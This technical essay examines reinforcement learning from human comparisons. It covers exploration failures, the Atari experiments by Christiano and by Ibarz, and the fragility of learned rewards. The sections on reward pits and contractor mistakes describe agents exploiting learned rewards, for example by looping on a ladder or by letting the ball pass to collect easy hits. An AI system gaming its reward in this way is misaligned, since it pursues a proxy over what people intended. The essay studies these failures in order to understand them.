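The figure of 49 successes also assumes that the policy stays random, but the policy changes once training starts. The reward model's initial scores are arbitrary, and they can make the policy favour one action before any useful answer arrives. If this lowers the probability of the correct action from 50% to 40% at every decision point, the expected number of successes in 50,000 episodes falls from 49 to about 5. If it raises the probability to 60%, the number rises to about 302. A small initial bias can therefore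 change the number of useful clips by a factor of nearly 60, because the agent has to choose correctly ten times in a row.

Demonstrations remove the need to search for the goal. Every expert episode reaches it by the same path, so a single demonstration shows the correct action at all ten decision points, and behavioural cloning only has to memorise them. The imitators in this experiment had 50,000 such episodes, whereas a random policy would have found 49. The imitators' success on Branching is therefore weak evidence of how efficiently they learn.

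### An expert who starts somewhere else

InitShift is a tree with seven positions. From the root, the agent goes left or right to one of two branches, and from there left or right again to a leaf. The leaves on the left branch have rewards of 1 and −1, and those on the right branch have rewards of −1 and 2. The expert starts at the root and turns right twice, to the leaf worth 2. The learner starts on the left branch, so it can only choose between the leaves worth 1 and −1.

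The expert never visits that branch. Its behaviour is evidence that the leaf it chose is better than the others, but it is not evidence about how the two left-hand leaves compare with each other. The formula that Jeon and colleagues used for a demonstration makes this exact. With $\beta = 1$, and the leaves in order from left to right, the probability that the demonstrator goes to the leaf worth 2 is

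$$P = \frac{e^{2}}{e^{1} + e^{-1} + e^{-1} + e^{2}} \approx 0.68$$

If the two left-hand leaves swap their rewards, the first two terms of the sum change places and $P$ stays the same. A learner that began with both arrangements equally likely would still give each a probability of 50% after any number of demonstrations.

Some algorithms did worse than the random policy. The expert always turned right, so algorithms that learned a reward for each combination of state and action tended to give turning right a positive score in general. The learner then turned right on the left branch and reached the leaf worth −1. Algorithms whose reward depended only on the state performed closer to the random policy.

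The task is trivial for the comparison learner. A random policy on the left branch visits the two leaves equally often, so half of all queries show both leaves, and one answer to such a query is enough to tell which is better. The chance that none of ten queries shows both leaves is 1 in 1,024, the same as the chance that one random episode succeeds in Branching.

Demonstrations would have worked on InitShift too if the expert had started where the learner starts. DAgger, which Freire and colleagues did not test, should also have worked, because it collects the expert's actions in states that the learner has reached. In both tasks, the outcome depended on whether the data covered the choices that the learner had to make. A demonstrator can show states that the learner would take too long to find, but may have no reason to visit others that appear in the learner's own clips.

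### How the comparison loop can trap itself

Freire and colleagues argue that the loop can lose a goal the learner has found by luck, because the queries and the policy depend on each other. That would make the low odds of finding a goal a bigger problem.

The labeller can judge only states that the policy visits, and the policy is trained to maximise predicted reward. Suppose that halfway through training the policy happens to reach a new state better than any it has visited. No comparison has included this state, so the reward model's prediction for it is arbitrary. By then the policy has learned to reach states with fairly high predicted reward, so the prediction for the new state is probably lower. Training therefore steers the policy away from the new state, later queries don't include it, and the wrong prediction stays uncorrected.

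In an invented example, the familiar state has a reward of 1, which the model has learned correctly, and the new state has a reward of 3. The model's predictions for new states follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The probability that it predicts a reward below 1 for the new state is then 84%. If the familiar state had a reward of 2, the probability of a prediction below that would be 98%. So a policy becomes less likely to pursue a better state as its existing behaviour improves.

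Say the prediction for the new state is −0.5. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model gives the new state a probability of

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{1.5}} \approx 0.18$$

of winning a comparison with the familiar one. A synthetic labeller that makes no mistakes would choose the new state, which leaves a prediction error of 0.82 and produces a large correction. This is exactly the kind of query that teaches a lot, and the policy's own training makes it rare.

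How rarely a random query shows one state of each kind depends on how quickly the policy settles. Suppose the policy visits the new state with probability $1/(1 + e^{1.5/T})$, where the temperature $T$ measures how random the policy still is. At $T = 1$ it visits the new state 18% of the time, and about 30 of every 100 random queries show one state of each kind. At $T = 0.25$ it visits the new state 0.25% of the time, and a set of 100 queries contains such a pair less than half the time. A few hundred late answers may therefore fail to correct a reward model that a few early ones would have corrected.

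Overestimates tend to correct themselves. If the model predicts too high a reward for a bad new state, the policy goes there often, the labeller is asked about it, and the answers bring the prediction down. Underestimates prevent this correction because they lead the policy to avoid the state.

This also explains why repeated runs can end so differently. The random seed sets the reward model's initial predictions and influences which states the early policy visits. In ordinary supervised learning, more data from the same source would gradually reduce the effect of these chance differences, but here they determine what data is collected next. Across the suite, Freire and colleagues saw some runs of the comparison learner match the expert and others finish little better than random.

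### When the argument fails

The argument's weak point is its premise that the prediction for an unseen state is arbitrary. A neural network generalises, so it may correctly give a high score to an unseen state that resembles good ones. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) analyses when generalisation is enough for a greedy learner in a simpler setting, the bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and receives a noisy numerical reward. A greedy learner always picks the arm that currently looks best and never explores on purpose.

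Their answer turns on what they call a decoy. Let $f^*$ be the true reward function, with best arm $a^*$, and let $f_{\text{dec}}$ be another function that the learner considers possible, with best arm $a_{\text{dec}}$. The function $f_{\text{dec}}$ is a decoy if

$$f_{\text{dec}}(a_{\text{dec}}) = f^*(a_{\text{dec}}) < f^*(a^*)$$

A learner that has settled on the decoy's arm receives, on average, the reward that the wrong function predicts, so it has no reason to switch arms. Slivkins and colleagues prove that if no decoy exists, the greedy learner's average loss per round shrinks to zero. If one exists and the learner starts with a single sample of each arm, it has a nonzero, though possibly very small, probability of getting stuck permanently.

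A learner that doesn't explore can succeed or fail on a problem with two arms. If it knows that the arms' average rewards add up to 1, it can learn that one arm averages 0.4, infer that the other averages 0.6, and switch without exploring. Without that knowledge, it can get stuck on the worse arm. Suppose each arm gives a reward of either 0 or 1, and the better arm gives 1 in 90% of rounds and the other in 50%. There is a 5% chance that the better arm's first sample is 0 and the other's is 1. The better arm's average then stays at 0 and the other's can never fall that low, so the learner never tries the better arm again. At least one run in 20 therefore fails permanently, even though the same algorithm usually succeeds on the same problem in other runs.

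These theorems concern numerical rewards, so they don't apply directly to comparisons. If anything, comparisons should make decoys more common, because a greedy bandit learner at least finds out how much reward its favourite arm gives, whereas comparing one hover with another shows only which is better. Slivkins and colleagues also found that the greedy learner fails on almost every instance of several standard bandit problems, including some with rewards that are a linear function of the arm's features. Some generalisation between arms therefore doesn't guarantee that the learner will escape a decoy.

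The learner also avoids the trap if it initially predicts higher rewards for every unseen state than for the familiar ones. The policy then visits each unseen state in turn, and people's answers lower the predictions for those that turn out to be worse. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) describes methods for language models that deliberately create this situation by adding a term when fitting the reward model, so that it overestimates uncertain rewards. The alternative, which the paper calls passive exploration, relies on whatever randomness the policy has. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that passive exploration can fail to find a near-optimal policy unless the initial policy already covers the relevant behaviour well.

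*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a case in which the standard loss for comparisons undid a useful high guess about unvisited squares. The agent moved around a grid containing tomatoes and started with a reward function written by a designer. Its behaviour was compared with that of a reference policy that visited only three of the tomato squares. Fitting the standard loss gave high scores to the reference policy's moves, so the agent copied them and did not explore the tomatoes on the other side of the grid. A modified loss worked substantially better. It favoured changing the reward only where the reward ranked a pair wrongly, and then only downwards, so the scores of unvisited squares stayed high. Here the scores of familiar states were too high, whereas Freire and colleagues describe a new state whose score is too low. Either error is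 enough to prevent exploration, because the policy responds to the difference between the scores of familiar and new states.

### Noise that made the runs more alike

Freire and colleagues looked for signs of entanglement in another task, NoisyObs. The agent starts in a corner of a seven-by-seven grid and has to reach the centre and stay there. It observes its two coordinates and a list of random numbers irrelevant to the task. They ran the comparison learner 24 times at each of several list lengths from 5 to 500. Each run lasted three million timesteps.

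More noise lowered the best score of any run, but it also brought the runs' scores closer together. As a result, the average score was higher with 50 noise numbers than with 5, where the runs varied widely, or with 500, where even the best runs did poorly.

In their interpretation, noise kept the policy from settling too soon. Random inputs make the policy act less predictably, so its clips stay varied and the labeller still has something to compare. But the noise also makes the true reward harder to recover. In a loosely related result, Slivkins and colleagues found that a greedy learner can succeed on some problems if the situations it faces are varied enough, because the variety leads it to make different choices without deliberate exploration.

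Freire and colleagues present that interpretation as a conjecture, and the experiment does not prove it. The added numbers affect both the policy and the reward model, so the noise might have made the runs more stable in some other way, for instance by changing how the reward model generalised. A better test would change only the clips.

### Three remedies

Freire and colleagues tried three modifications, one of which comes close to that test. They left the training procedure unchanged but replaced 10% of the policy's actions with random ones when recording clips for comparison (epsilon-greedy sampling, with epsilon equal to 0.1). The other two modifications were a lower learning rate for the policy, so that it would stay random for longer, and a bonus for exploration.

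The bonus came from random network distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights. The first network makes large errors on unfamiliar inputs, and the agent receives extra reward in proportion to the error. Freire and colleagues trained the first network only on behaviour that had appeared in queries, so the bonus favoured behaviour the labeller had rarely seen, even if the policy did it all the time.

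| Change | What it gained | What it cost |
|---|---|---|
| Slower policy learning | Better scores on NoisyObs and a modest gain on Branching | Helped Branching less than the other two changes |
| Epsilon-greedy sampling | The most stable results, with gains on Branching, NoisyObs and LargestSum | No clear loss on any task |
| Exploration bonus | Gains on Branching, NoisyObs and LargestSum | Poor results on Parabola and ProcGoal |

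In LargestSum, the agent sees 50 numbers and must say which half has the larger sum. The exploration bonus probably helped there by giving the labeller a more even mix of right and wrong answers to compare. In Parabola the agent follows a curve, and in ProcGoal it walks to a target on a large grid. Both have so many states that the agent can always find a new one, and Freire and colleagues suspect that the bonus kept it exploring when it should have been improving.

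The success of epsilon-greedy sampling is the study's best evidence for the entanglement argument, because the sampling changes the clips directly and affects the policy through people's answers about those clips.

Occasional random actions are good for exposing a single mistake in otherwise good behaviour, but they are a poor way to find a distant goal from scratch. In Branching, a policy that has learned nothing already picks each action half the time, so replacing some of its actions with random ones leaves its success rate at 1 in 1,024. A policy that has settled on the wrong action at all ten points has a 5% chance of taking the correct one at each, so its chance of reaching the goal is about one in ten trillion. But if the policy has settled on the correct action at nine points and the wrong one at the tenth, about 1 clip in 32 now reaches the goal, where previously none did.

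The imitation library has an option that produces longer detours. In some episodes it switches at random between the trained policy and a fully random one, and it can stay with the random policy for several steps. This option is off by default, but the library does collect a tenth of all comparisons from an untrained agent before policy training begins, unless this setting is changed. Its documentation recommends this to avoid "irreversibly learning a bad policy from an untrained reward".

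Later work has found the same lack of variety in methods that were meant to prevent it. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB²*, trained a group of agents to reach the corner of a two-dimensional map and gave each agent its own reward model from an ensemble. The reward models turned out nearly alike, and the agents' paths overlapped heavily. If the models had represented different views of what the labeller might want, the agents should have taken different paths. In further tests, agents trained this way performed much like a single agent with one reward model and no measure of uncertainty.

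Their alternative rewards the difference directly. A classifier learns to tell which agent visited a given state, and agent $i$ trains on

$$r(s) + \lambda \log q(i \mid s)$$

where $r(s)$ is the shared reward model's score for state $s$, $q(i \mid s)$ is the classifier's probability that agent $i$ was the visitor, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the bonus. One agent always trains on the predicted reward alone. The others receive the bonus only while their own predicted reward stays above a set fraction of that agent's. This condition keeps the group from wandering off into behaviour that nobody wants, but it relies on the same predictions that the entanglement argument calls into question. An agent that found a good state with a very low score could lose its bonus for going there. *UBP2* (2026) instead directs exploration by uncertainty, and starts without any demonstrations or previously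 collected behaviour.

### Runs that diverged for another reason

Poor exploration did not cause all of the variation between runs. The comparison learner's results also varied enormously on EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, two tasks with only three states each and almost nothing to explore. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until ten timesteps have passed, or go to a third state that ends the episode. Every state has a reward of 1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should keep the episode going, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should end it as soon as it can.

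The implementation compared clips of equal length. In EarlyTerm+, every two-step clip has a total reward of 2, whether it comes from a long episode or a short one, so the labeller sees no difference between any two clips. A reward model fits these answers best by giving every state the same score, but the answers don't determine whether that score is positive or negative. The agent prolongs the episode if the score is positive and ends it if the score is negative. The sign depends on the reward model's random starting weights, so some runs matched the expert by luck and others did no better than random.

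More exploration would not help here, because the agent already visits all three states and the labeller would still see ties. Comparing whole episodes would help, because ten timesteps at 1 point each clearly beat two. Making every episode the same length removes the problem.

Learning from demonstrations can also fail. Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of GAIL. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, and the third did the reverse. Each implementation had a built-in bias towards positive or negative rewards and succeeded where that bias happened to suit the task.

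Such a bias can make a method look better than it is. According to the imitation documentation, the learner only has to get the sign of the reward right on some popular test tasks, because the rule for ending an episode provides the rest of the information it needs. By default, the library no longer trains GAIL or the comparison loop on episodes of varying length. The seals package, which contains the DERAIL tasks, includes versions of common benchmarks without such clues. The usual version of Lunar Lander has such a clue, which may have contributed to the differences between its three runs.

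## Atari games in which comparisons alone made no progress

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested the comparison loop on seven Atari games. For each game, contractors answered 5,500 queries, which took about five hours, and the researchers did one training run with those answers. They also did three runs per setting with a synthetic labeller that preferred the clip with more points. They blacked out the on-screen score so that the reward model could not read it.

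On most of the games, people's answers worked about as well as the same number of synthetic ones, or slightly worse. In Enduro they worked much better, and in Q\*bert much worse.

Enduro is a car race in which the agent has to overtake other cars. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes any, so A3C, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in these experiments, learned the game poorly even from the true reward. The synthetic labeller, which judges clips by the same reward, was little help. People tended to prefer clips that showed progress towards passing a car, so their comparisons could guide the agent before it had passed one. The run trained on these comparisons scored higher than A3C did with the true reward.

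In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours. The agent trained on people's answers never completed the first level, while the agent trained on synthetic answers eventually performed almost as well as one trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that 1.7-second clips of this game may be hard to judge, and that contractors' uneven pace could have concentrated the labels on a narrow part of the agent's behaviour. The failure could also be due to chance, because each game had only one human-labelled run.

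### Nine games and four set-ups

The seven games included none of the Atari games that are hardest to explore. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added three of these: Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. It kept six of the earlier games and dropped Space Invaders because the team had no demonstrations for it.

Ibarz and colleagues expected comparisons alone to run into two problems. First, an agent that explores at random, guided only by preferences, visits few kinds of situation, so its clips are alike and choosing between them conveys little. Second, comparisons convey information slowly. At their assumed rate of 750 answers an hour, a person can supply at most 750 bits an hour, and usually much less.

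An expert game tester recorded the demonstrations, playing three to nine episodes of each game. For Montezuma's Revenge this took only about 20 minutes, during which the tester could have answered about 250 queries.

To combine both kinds of data, the agent first learns to imitate the demonstrations. People or a synthetic labeller then compare clips of the imitator's play, the reward model learns from the answers, and the ordinary comparison loop begins. The agent uses a version of DQN, an algorithm that estimates a value $Q(o,a)$ for each action $a$ given what is on the screen, $o$, and usually takes the action with the highest value. Imitation enters as an extra loss on the demonstrated screens:

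$$J_E = \max_a\big[Q(o,a) + m(a)\big] - Q(o,a_E)$$

Here $a_E$ is the demonstrator's action, and $m(a)$ is 0 for that action and 1 for every other. The loss is zero only when the demonstrated action's value is at least 1 higher than that of every other action. This loss applies throughout training, so the demonstrations keep influencing the policy after the comparisons begin.

Ibarz and colleagues compared four set-ups:

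- imitation of the demonstrations, with no comparisons
- comparisons alone, as in 2017 but with DQN in place of A3C
- demonstrations and comparisons
- demonstrations and comparisons, plus extra labels generated automatically from the demonstrations

Each set-up that used comparisons had four label schedules, with 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and about 1,100 labels. Each experiment consisted of three runs of 50 million steps, or about 926 hours of play per run. Most experiments used a synthetic labeller. The software drew clips at random because choosing them by ensemble disagreement had brought no improvement.

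### The scores

The table gives average scores on the full schedule of 6,800 labels. The last column shows what the same kind of agent achieved with demonstrations and the true reward.

| Game | Demonstrator | Comparisons alone | Demonstrations, comparisons and automatic labels | Demonstrations and true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
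| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | No gain from more labels | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents that learned from comparisons alone made no progress on any labelling schedule. In Hero, six times as many labels made no difference. In Q\*bert, agents with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels did better than agents with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations.

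A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, improved scores significantly, and half of them did about as well as the full set. Ibarz and colleagues put all the games on a common scale, from 0 for random play to 1 for the best result in any set-up. On that scale, the worst game with demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 comparisons scored higher than the median game with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations.

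Ibarz and colleagues plot the standard deviation across the three runs, but their table gives only rounded averages. Some of those averages suggest a lot of noise. Without demonstrations, the average score on Q\*bert was 7,800 with 3,400 labels and 5,800 with twice as many, while the average on Breakout rose from 40 to 100. Ibarz and colleagues describe Breakout as especially noisy, because its score depends on whether a run happens to discover one particular trick.

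### Why more labels did not help

To score its first points in Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb down ladders, cross a room, jump over a rolling skull and climb up to a key. A mistake at almost any stage loses it a life. If the agent scores no points in either clip of a query, the synthetic labeller declares a tie.

A tie has a label of one half, and a reward model that gives every clip the same score also predicts one half. Its prediction error is zero, so training on 6,800 ties would not change it.

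Christiano and colleagues reported that ties never made up a large majority of their data, but in Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, Ibarz and colleagues found a high proportion of pairs in which neither clip earned any reward. This is more direct evidence of missing coverage than the Lunar Lander experiment provides, because nobody published the queries from its hovering runs.

Even if the agent had found the key now and then, the labeller would rarely have seen it happen. A run of 50 million steps contains two million clips of 25 steps, and the labeller sees 13,600 of them in 6,800 comparisons, or one in 147. The agent would therefore have to reach the key about 147 times, on average, for the labeller to see it once. The odds also worsen during training, because the query rate falls to about one eleventh of its initial level by the end.

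The experiment doesn't settle how demonstrations solved the problem. Demonstrations gave the policy good actions to copy, which also gave people better clips to compare. Ibarz and colleagues did not test adding demonstrated clips to the queries without also training the policy to imitate. The team also asked for comparisons between pairs of demonstrated clips so that the reward model would cover more of the game, but this made no difference to agents already learning from demonstrations. When they gradually removed the imitation loss during training, scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye fell, so better clips could not fully replace direct guidance of the policy.

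### Evidence against demonstrations, and against comparisons

Demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro. The tester who gave them averaged only 641 points, while agents that learned from comparisons alone scored 1,600. The imitation loss kept pulling the policy towards the tester's driving, and phasing it out raised the score. Phasing it out lowered the score in Montezuma's Revenge, so no single setting suited both games.

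In Seaquest, a submarine game, the demonstrations were excellent but did not help. The submarine has to surface for air, and the agent never learned to do so, although the tester must have surfaced many times to average over 74,000 points. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this to the reward. The synthetic labeller penalised the end of a game only slightly, and the agent could more than make up for the penalty by staying underwater and shooting.

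They also point out that comparisons convey the size of a reward poorly. A clip worth 10 points gets the same label when it loses to a clip worth 11 as when it loses to one worth 100. The reward model can learn that 100 is much better than 11 only if it sees pairs that link them through amounts in between. In Seaquest, surfacing with a full load of divers earns far more than shooting a fish, but the labels did not convey how much more.

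The choice of algorithm also mattered. With synthetic comparisons and no demonstrations, A3C had scored 0 in Enduro in 2017, while DQN scored between 1,400 and 1,600 with a similar number of labels, so random exploration was an obstacle only for A3C. A3C had the advantage in Q\*bert, where it had reached 13,000 from 5,500 comparisons alone, nearly the 14,000 that DQN reached with demonstrations and automatic labels. Demonstrations may therefore have helped in Q\*bert partly by making up for a weakness of DQN. There are no A3C results from comparisons in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, so it is unclear whether a different algorithm would have made progress there.

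Imitation alone was not enough either. Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat pure imitation in every game except Private Eye, according to the results section, or in seven of the nine games, according to the abstract. In six games, the combination did better on every schedule, even the smallest. Pure imitation also suffers from the compounding errors of behavioural cloning.

In Private Eye, a detective game in which points are rare, the agent performed much worse when comparisons were added to demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues do not explain why, but their method of rescaling rewards may have contributed. It sets the standard deviation of the reward model's outputs over the labelled clips to 0.05. If nearly all the answers are ties, the model should give nearly equal rewards everywhere, and the small remaining differences are mostly accidental. If their standard deviation were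 0.001, rescaling would multiply them by 50, and the agent would then abandon good demonstrated behaviour to pursue them. The drop in performance disappeared when the demonstrations also supplied labels.

### Labels made from demonstrations

The automatic labels require no additional human time. At the start of training, the software pairs each clip from the first batch of queries with a random clip from the demonstrations and labels the demonstration clip as better. A first batch of 500 queries contains 1,000 clips, so it yields 1,000 extra comparisons.

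These labels are useful because they replace ties. Suppose a demonstrated clip shows the player crossing the third room of Montezuma's Revenge without earning any points. The synthetic labeller would rate it equal to a clip of the agent jumping on the spot in the first room, but the automatic label ranks the demonstration higher. The agent's early clips come from an imitator that rarely gets far, so early rooms appear in both preferred and rejected clips, while later rooms appear almost only in preferred ones. The reward model therefore learns to score later rooms higher, which rewards the agent for moving on long before it earns more points.

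Scores rose in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, the three games that Ibarz and colleagues had added because they were difficult. The Private Eye score was 52,000, compared with 42,500 for an agent given demonstrations and the true reward. This may be because the automatic labels reward progress between the game's rare points, but with only three runs per experiment, it could also be due to chance.

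The automatic labels assume that anything the demonstrator did is better than what the agent did, which hurt performance in Breakout. The player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and high scores come from digging a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it, breaking bricks without any help. The demonstrator never did this and averaged 38 points, so the labels taught the reward model to favour ordinary rallies. They probably didn't mark tunnelling itself as bad, because the agent's early clips are unlikely to have contained any.

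These labels probably did limited damage because the software generated them only once, from the agent's earliest play. Brown and colleagues keep applying such rankings throughout training, and can also rank recorded failures below the agent's behaviour. In 16 runs per setting on four tasks, including Lunar Lander, their method beat a pipeline that first learned a reward from demonstrations and then refined it with comparisons. But no single mixture of feedback was always best, and they left video games to future work. A game like Breakout would be a hard test, because the method would keep ranking an agent that discovered tunnelling below a tester who hadn't.

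### Reward pits

Ibarz and colleagues expected people to do better than a synthetic labeller in the hard games, because only people can encourage an agent that has yet to score. They hired contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning to label clips for agents that also had demonstrations. Compared with synthetic labels, the contractors' labels led to similar scores in most games, better ones in Beamrider, and clearly worse ones in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

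The contractors tried to encourage exploration, and an analysis of their labels showed that they preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This led to what Ibarz and colleagues call reward pits, where the agent got stuck repeating the encouraged behaviour to no purpose.

Suppose a person sees the agent start down a ladder for the first time and prefers that clip to one in which it stands still. The person means that the agent should keep going. But the reward model receives only the last four frames of the game, so it gives the first descent and the hundredth the same score. The agent can collect that score repeatedly by climbing back up and starting down again.

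We can calculate how strong such a trap is. Ibarz and colleagues discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Say that one trip up and down the ladder takes 20 steps and earns 1 point at the end. Repeating it forever is worth

$$V = \frac{0.99^{20}}{1 - 0.99^{20}} \approx 4.5$$

If the key is 200 steps away and earns $R$, fetching it and then returning to the ladder is worth $0.99^{200}(R + V)$. This exceeds $V$, the value of staying on the ladder, only if $R$ is greater than about 29, the reward for 29 trips on the ladder. The agent may never have seen the key.

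More comparisons do not necessarily get the agent out of the loop, because a typical query now shows two clips of it at the ladder, just as the lander's queries showed two clips of hovering. In the experiments with contractors, new labels also arrived only about once every 1.2 million steps, so the agent could practise the loop for the equivalent of 22 hours of play before anyone could respond.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) had already discussed a related problem in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Earlier researchers had treated people's praise as a reward to maximise and found that agents learned to go round in circles collecting it. MacGlashan and colleagues argued that people praise a learner according to how its behaviour compares with what it usually does. In their experiment, people trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain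 squares, and rated each step between −50 and 50. The dog's behaviour was scripted, and in the last episode it always took the same safe but roundabout route. People gave the first step of that episode an average of 9.8 if the dog had previously walked straight through the forbidden squares, but −18.3 if it had taken the roundabout route all along.

Their model of such feedback is the advantage function,

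$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

where $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected future reward if the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy $\pi$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected reward if it follows $\pi$ from the start. Once the learner always takes action $a$, the two terms are equal and the praise should stop. A reward model trained on early praise goes on paying it. Comparisons between clips are a different kind of feedback from ratings of single steps, so the dog experiment supports this account of reward pits only by analogy.

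Other mistakes contributed to the poor results with human labels. In Montezuma's Revenge, contractors marked down clips in which the player died, although the game doesn't deduct points for dying. The agent became passive because standing still helped it stay alive. In Pong and Breakout, contractors valued hitting the ball more than scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more learned reward by letting the ball past and then getting an easy hit when play restarted. The 2017 instructions for Breakout began with "hit the ball with the paddle", so if these contractors received the same guide, they may only have been following it.

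Contractors also gave the wrong answer in 5% to 10% of queries. Ibarz and colleagues simulated such errors with the synthetic labeller and found that they mattered little in most games but did significant harm in Montezuma's Revenge. Errors do more harm when points are rare. If one query in 100 shows a real difference, and the labeller wrongly picks a winner in 5% of the others, mistaken preferences outnumber correct ones by about five to one. Reward pits therefore weren't the only cause of the failure in that game, and with only one human-labelled run to analyse, nobody can say how much they contributed.

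### When encouragement helps

Encouragement had worked in Enduro a year earlier, most likely because repeating the encouraged behaviour leads to success in that game. An agent that keeps gaining on the car in front will eventually pass it. The same applies to Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. After Christiano and colleagues told contractors to prefer clips in which Ant stood upright, it learned better from people than from synthetic answers. A robot that stays upright is in a good position to walk. In Montezuma's Revenge, however, the agent has to stop doing what earned the praise and do something new.

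Encouraging progress would also be safe if the agent lost as much reward by going back as it had gained by going forward. Suppose a function $\Phi$ scores how far the agent has got, and each move from state $s$ to state $s'$ earns $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. These rewards add up to zero on any path that returns to its starting point, so the trip up and down the ladder earns nothing. A person could in principle teach the agent this reward by preferring a clip of it standing still to one of it climbing back. They would have to do so consistently over thousands of comparisons between clips of under two seconds, and the instruction to judge only what happens in the clip makes this harder.

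The two experiments differed in other ways that may have mattered. Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari reward models on only the latest 3,000 labels, so early encouragement eventually dropped out of the training data, whereas Ibarz and colleagues kept every label. A3C could not learn Enduro without people's help, but DQN later learned it from synthetic answers alone.

*Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) describes Human Guided Exploration, a method that avoids this problem by never using people's answers as a reward. People see two states that the agent has visited and choose the one closer to a given goal. A model trained on these answers picks promising states, and the agent returns to one of them and acts at random from there. The software trains the policy separately, by treating a state that the agent reached on each recorded path as though it had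 been the goal and having the policy copy the actions that led to it. A wrong answer therefore wastes time by sending the agent to explore in the wrong place, but it does not teach the policy that the place is worth staying in.

Torne and colleagues' method did better than learning a reward from the comparisons on six simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, with four runs each and synthetic answers. It also learned a simulated kitchen task from 2,678 answers given by 109 people in 13 countries. They did not test it on Atari games, and someone must specify the goal as a state the agent could reach. Specifying such a state is straightforward for stacking blocks but harder for a game whose later rooms the agent has never seen.

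### Recent work on hard exploration

Montezuma's Revenge remains a standard test of exploration, but recent studies of it mostly assume access to the game's own score. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that an agent with a new exploration bonus made progress within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for random network distillation. Freire and colleagues had adapted the latter bonus for use with comparisons. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) separates searching for high-scoring play from training a policy, and tests this on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Venture, all hard games. An agent that finds the key this way could provide the clip that was missing from the comparisons, but neither study involves learning a reward from comparisons.

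A model can also identify the right goal without being able to reach it. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o, a model that accepts images and text, by showing it frames from the game and asking for the next action. GPT-4o correctly identified the key as the object to fetch but scored 0, compared with 4,753 for a human player. Similarly, a policy trained with a perfect reward model might never achieve the success that the reward model can recognise.

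Theory suggests that an agent can explore and still produce unhelpful queries. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) studied methods that deliberately overestimate uncertain rewards, the remedy described earlier for a learner that avoids unfamiliar states. In their simplified model of language model training, the learner picks among a fixed set of options and people compare the results. They show that these methods tend to collect comparisons that leave the most important uncertainties unresolved, and prove that the total loss relative to the best policy can grow in proportion to time for an exponentially long period. Their alternative chooses queries to reduce uncertainty about the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. Its total loss over $T$ rounds grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, where $\beta$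 is a positive setting that balances reward against staying close to earlier behaviour. At $\beta = 1$ this is $T^{2/3}$, so the average loss per round halves each time the number of rounds increases eightfold.

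## Learned rewards that fail outside the behaviour people compared

Most of the experiments so far judged a method by the policy it produced, for example by whether the spacecraft landed or the game score rose. But a good policy does not show that the reward model has learned what people want. The reward model changes many times during the comparison loop, and each version only has to steer the current policy towards slightly better behaviour. By the end of training, most clips of the table robot would show competent wiping. The reward model would then have been trained on many comparisons between neat and untidy strokes, but very few that show whether an arm waving in the air is getting closer to the cloth. A new robot would need guidance on that, even though the trained robot no longer does.

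In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested for this problem by relearning. They froze the finished reward model, trained a new agent on it from random starting weights, and measured the new agent's behaviour by the true reward. The new agent acts randomly at first and may encounter situations that the original agent never did, so the reward model has to be accurate beyond the original agent's usual behaviour.

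Anyone who needs a policy only for the training environment can keep the original agent and discard the reward model. McKinney and colleagues argue that a method that works only in this way learns a policy rather than a reward. A reward that passes the test could also be used to train a different kind of network, or with a better reinforcement learning algorithm later. Earlier studies, including some on language models, had reported such tests only briefly.

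### A better original agent and worse new ones

HalfCheetah is a simulated two-dimensional robot that runs along flat ground. Its true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for large motor commands. McKinney and colleagues used a synthetic labeller that chose between 50-timestep clips with Bradley-Terry probabilities. It answered 2,000 queries in 50 equal rounds. They varied how long the original agent trained between rounds, so that its total training ranged from one million to eight million timesteps. For each total, they learned ten rewards and trained 50 new agents, five on each reward.

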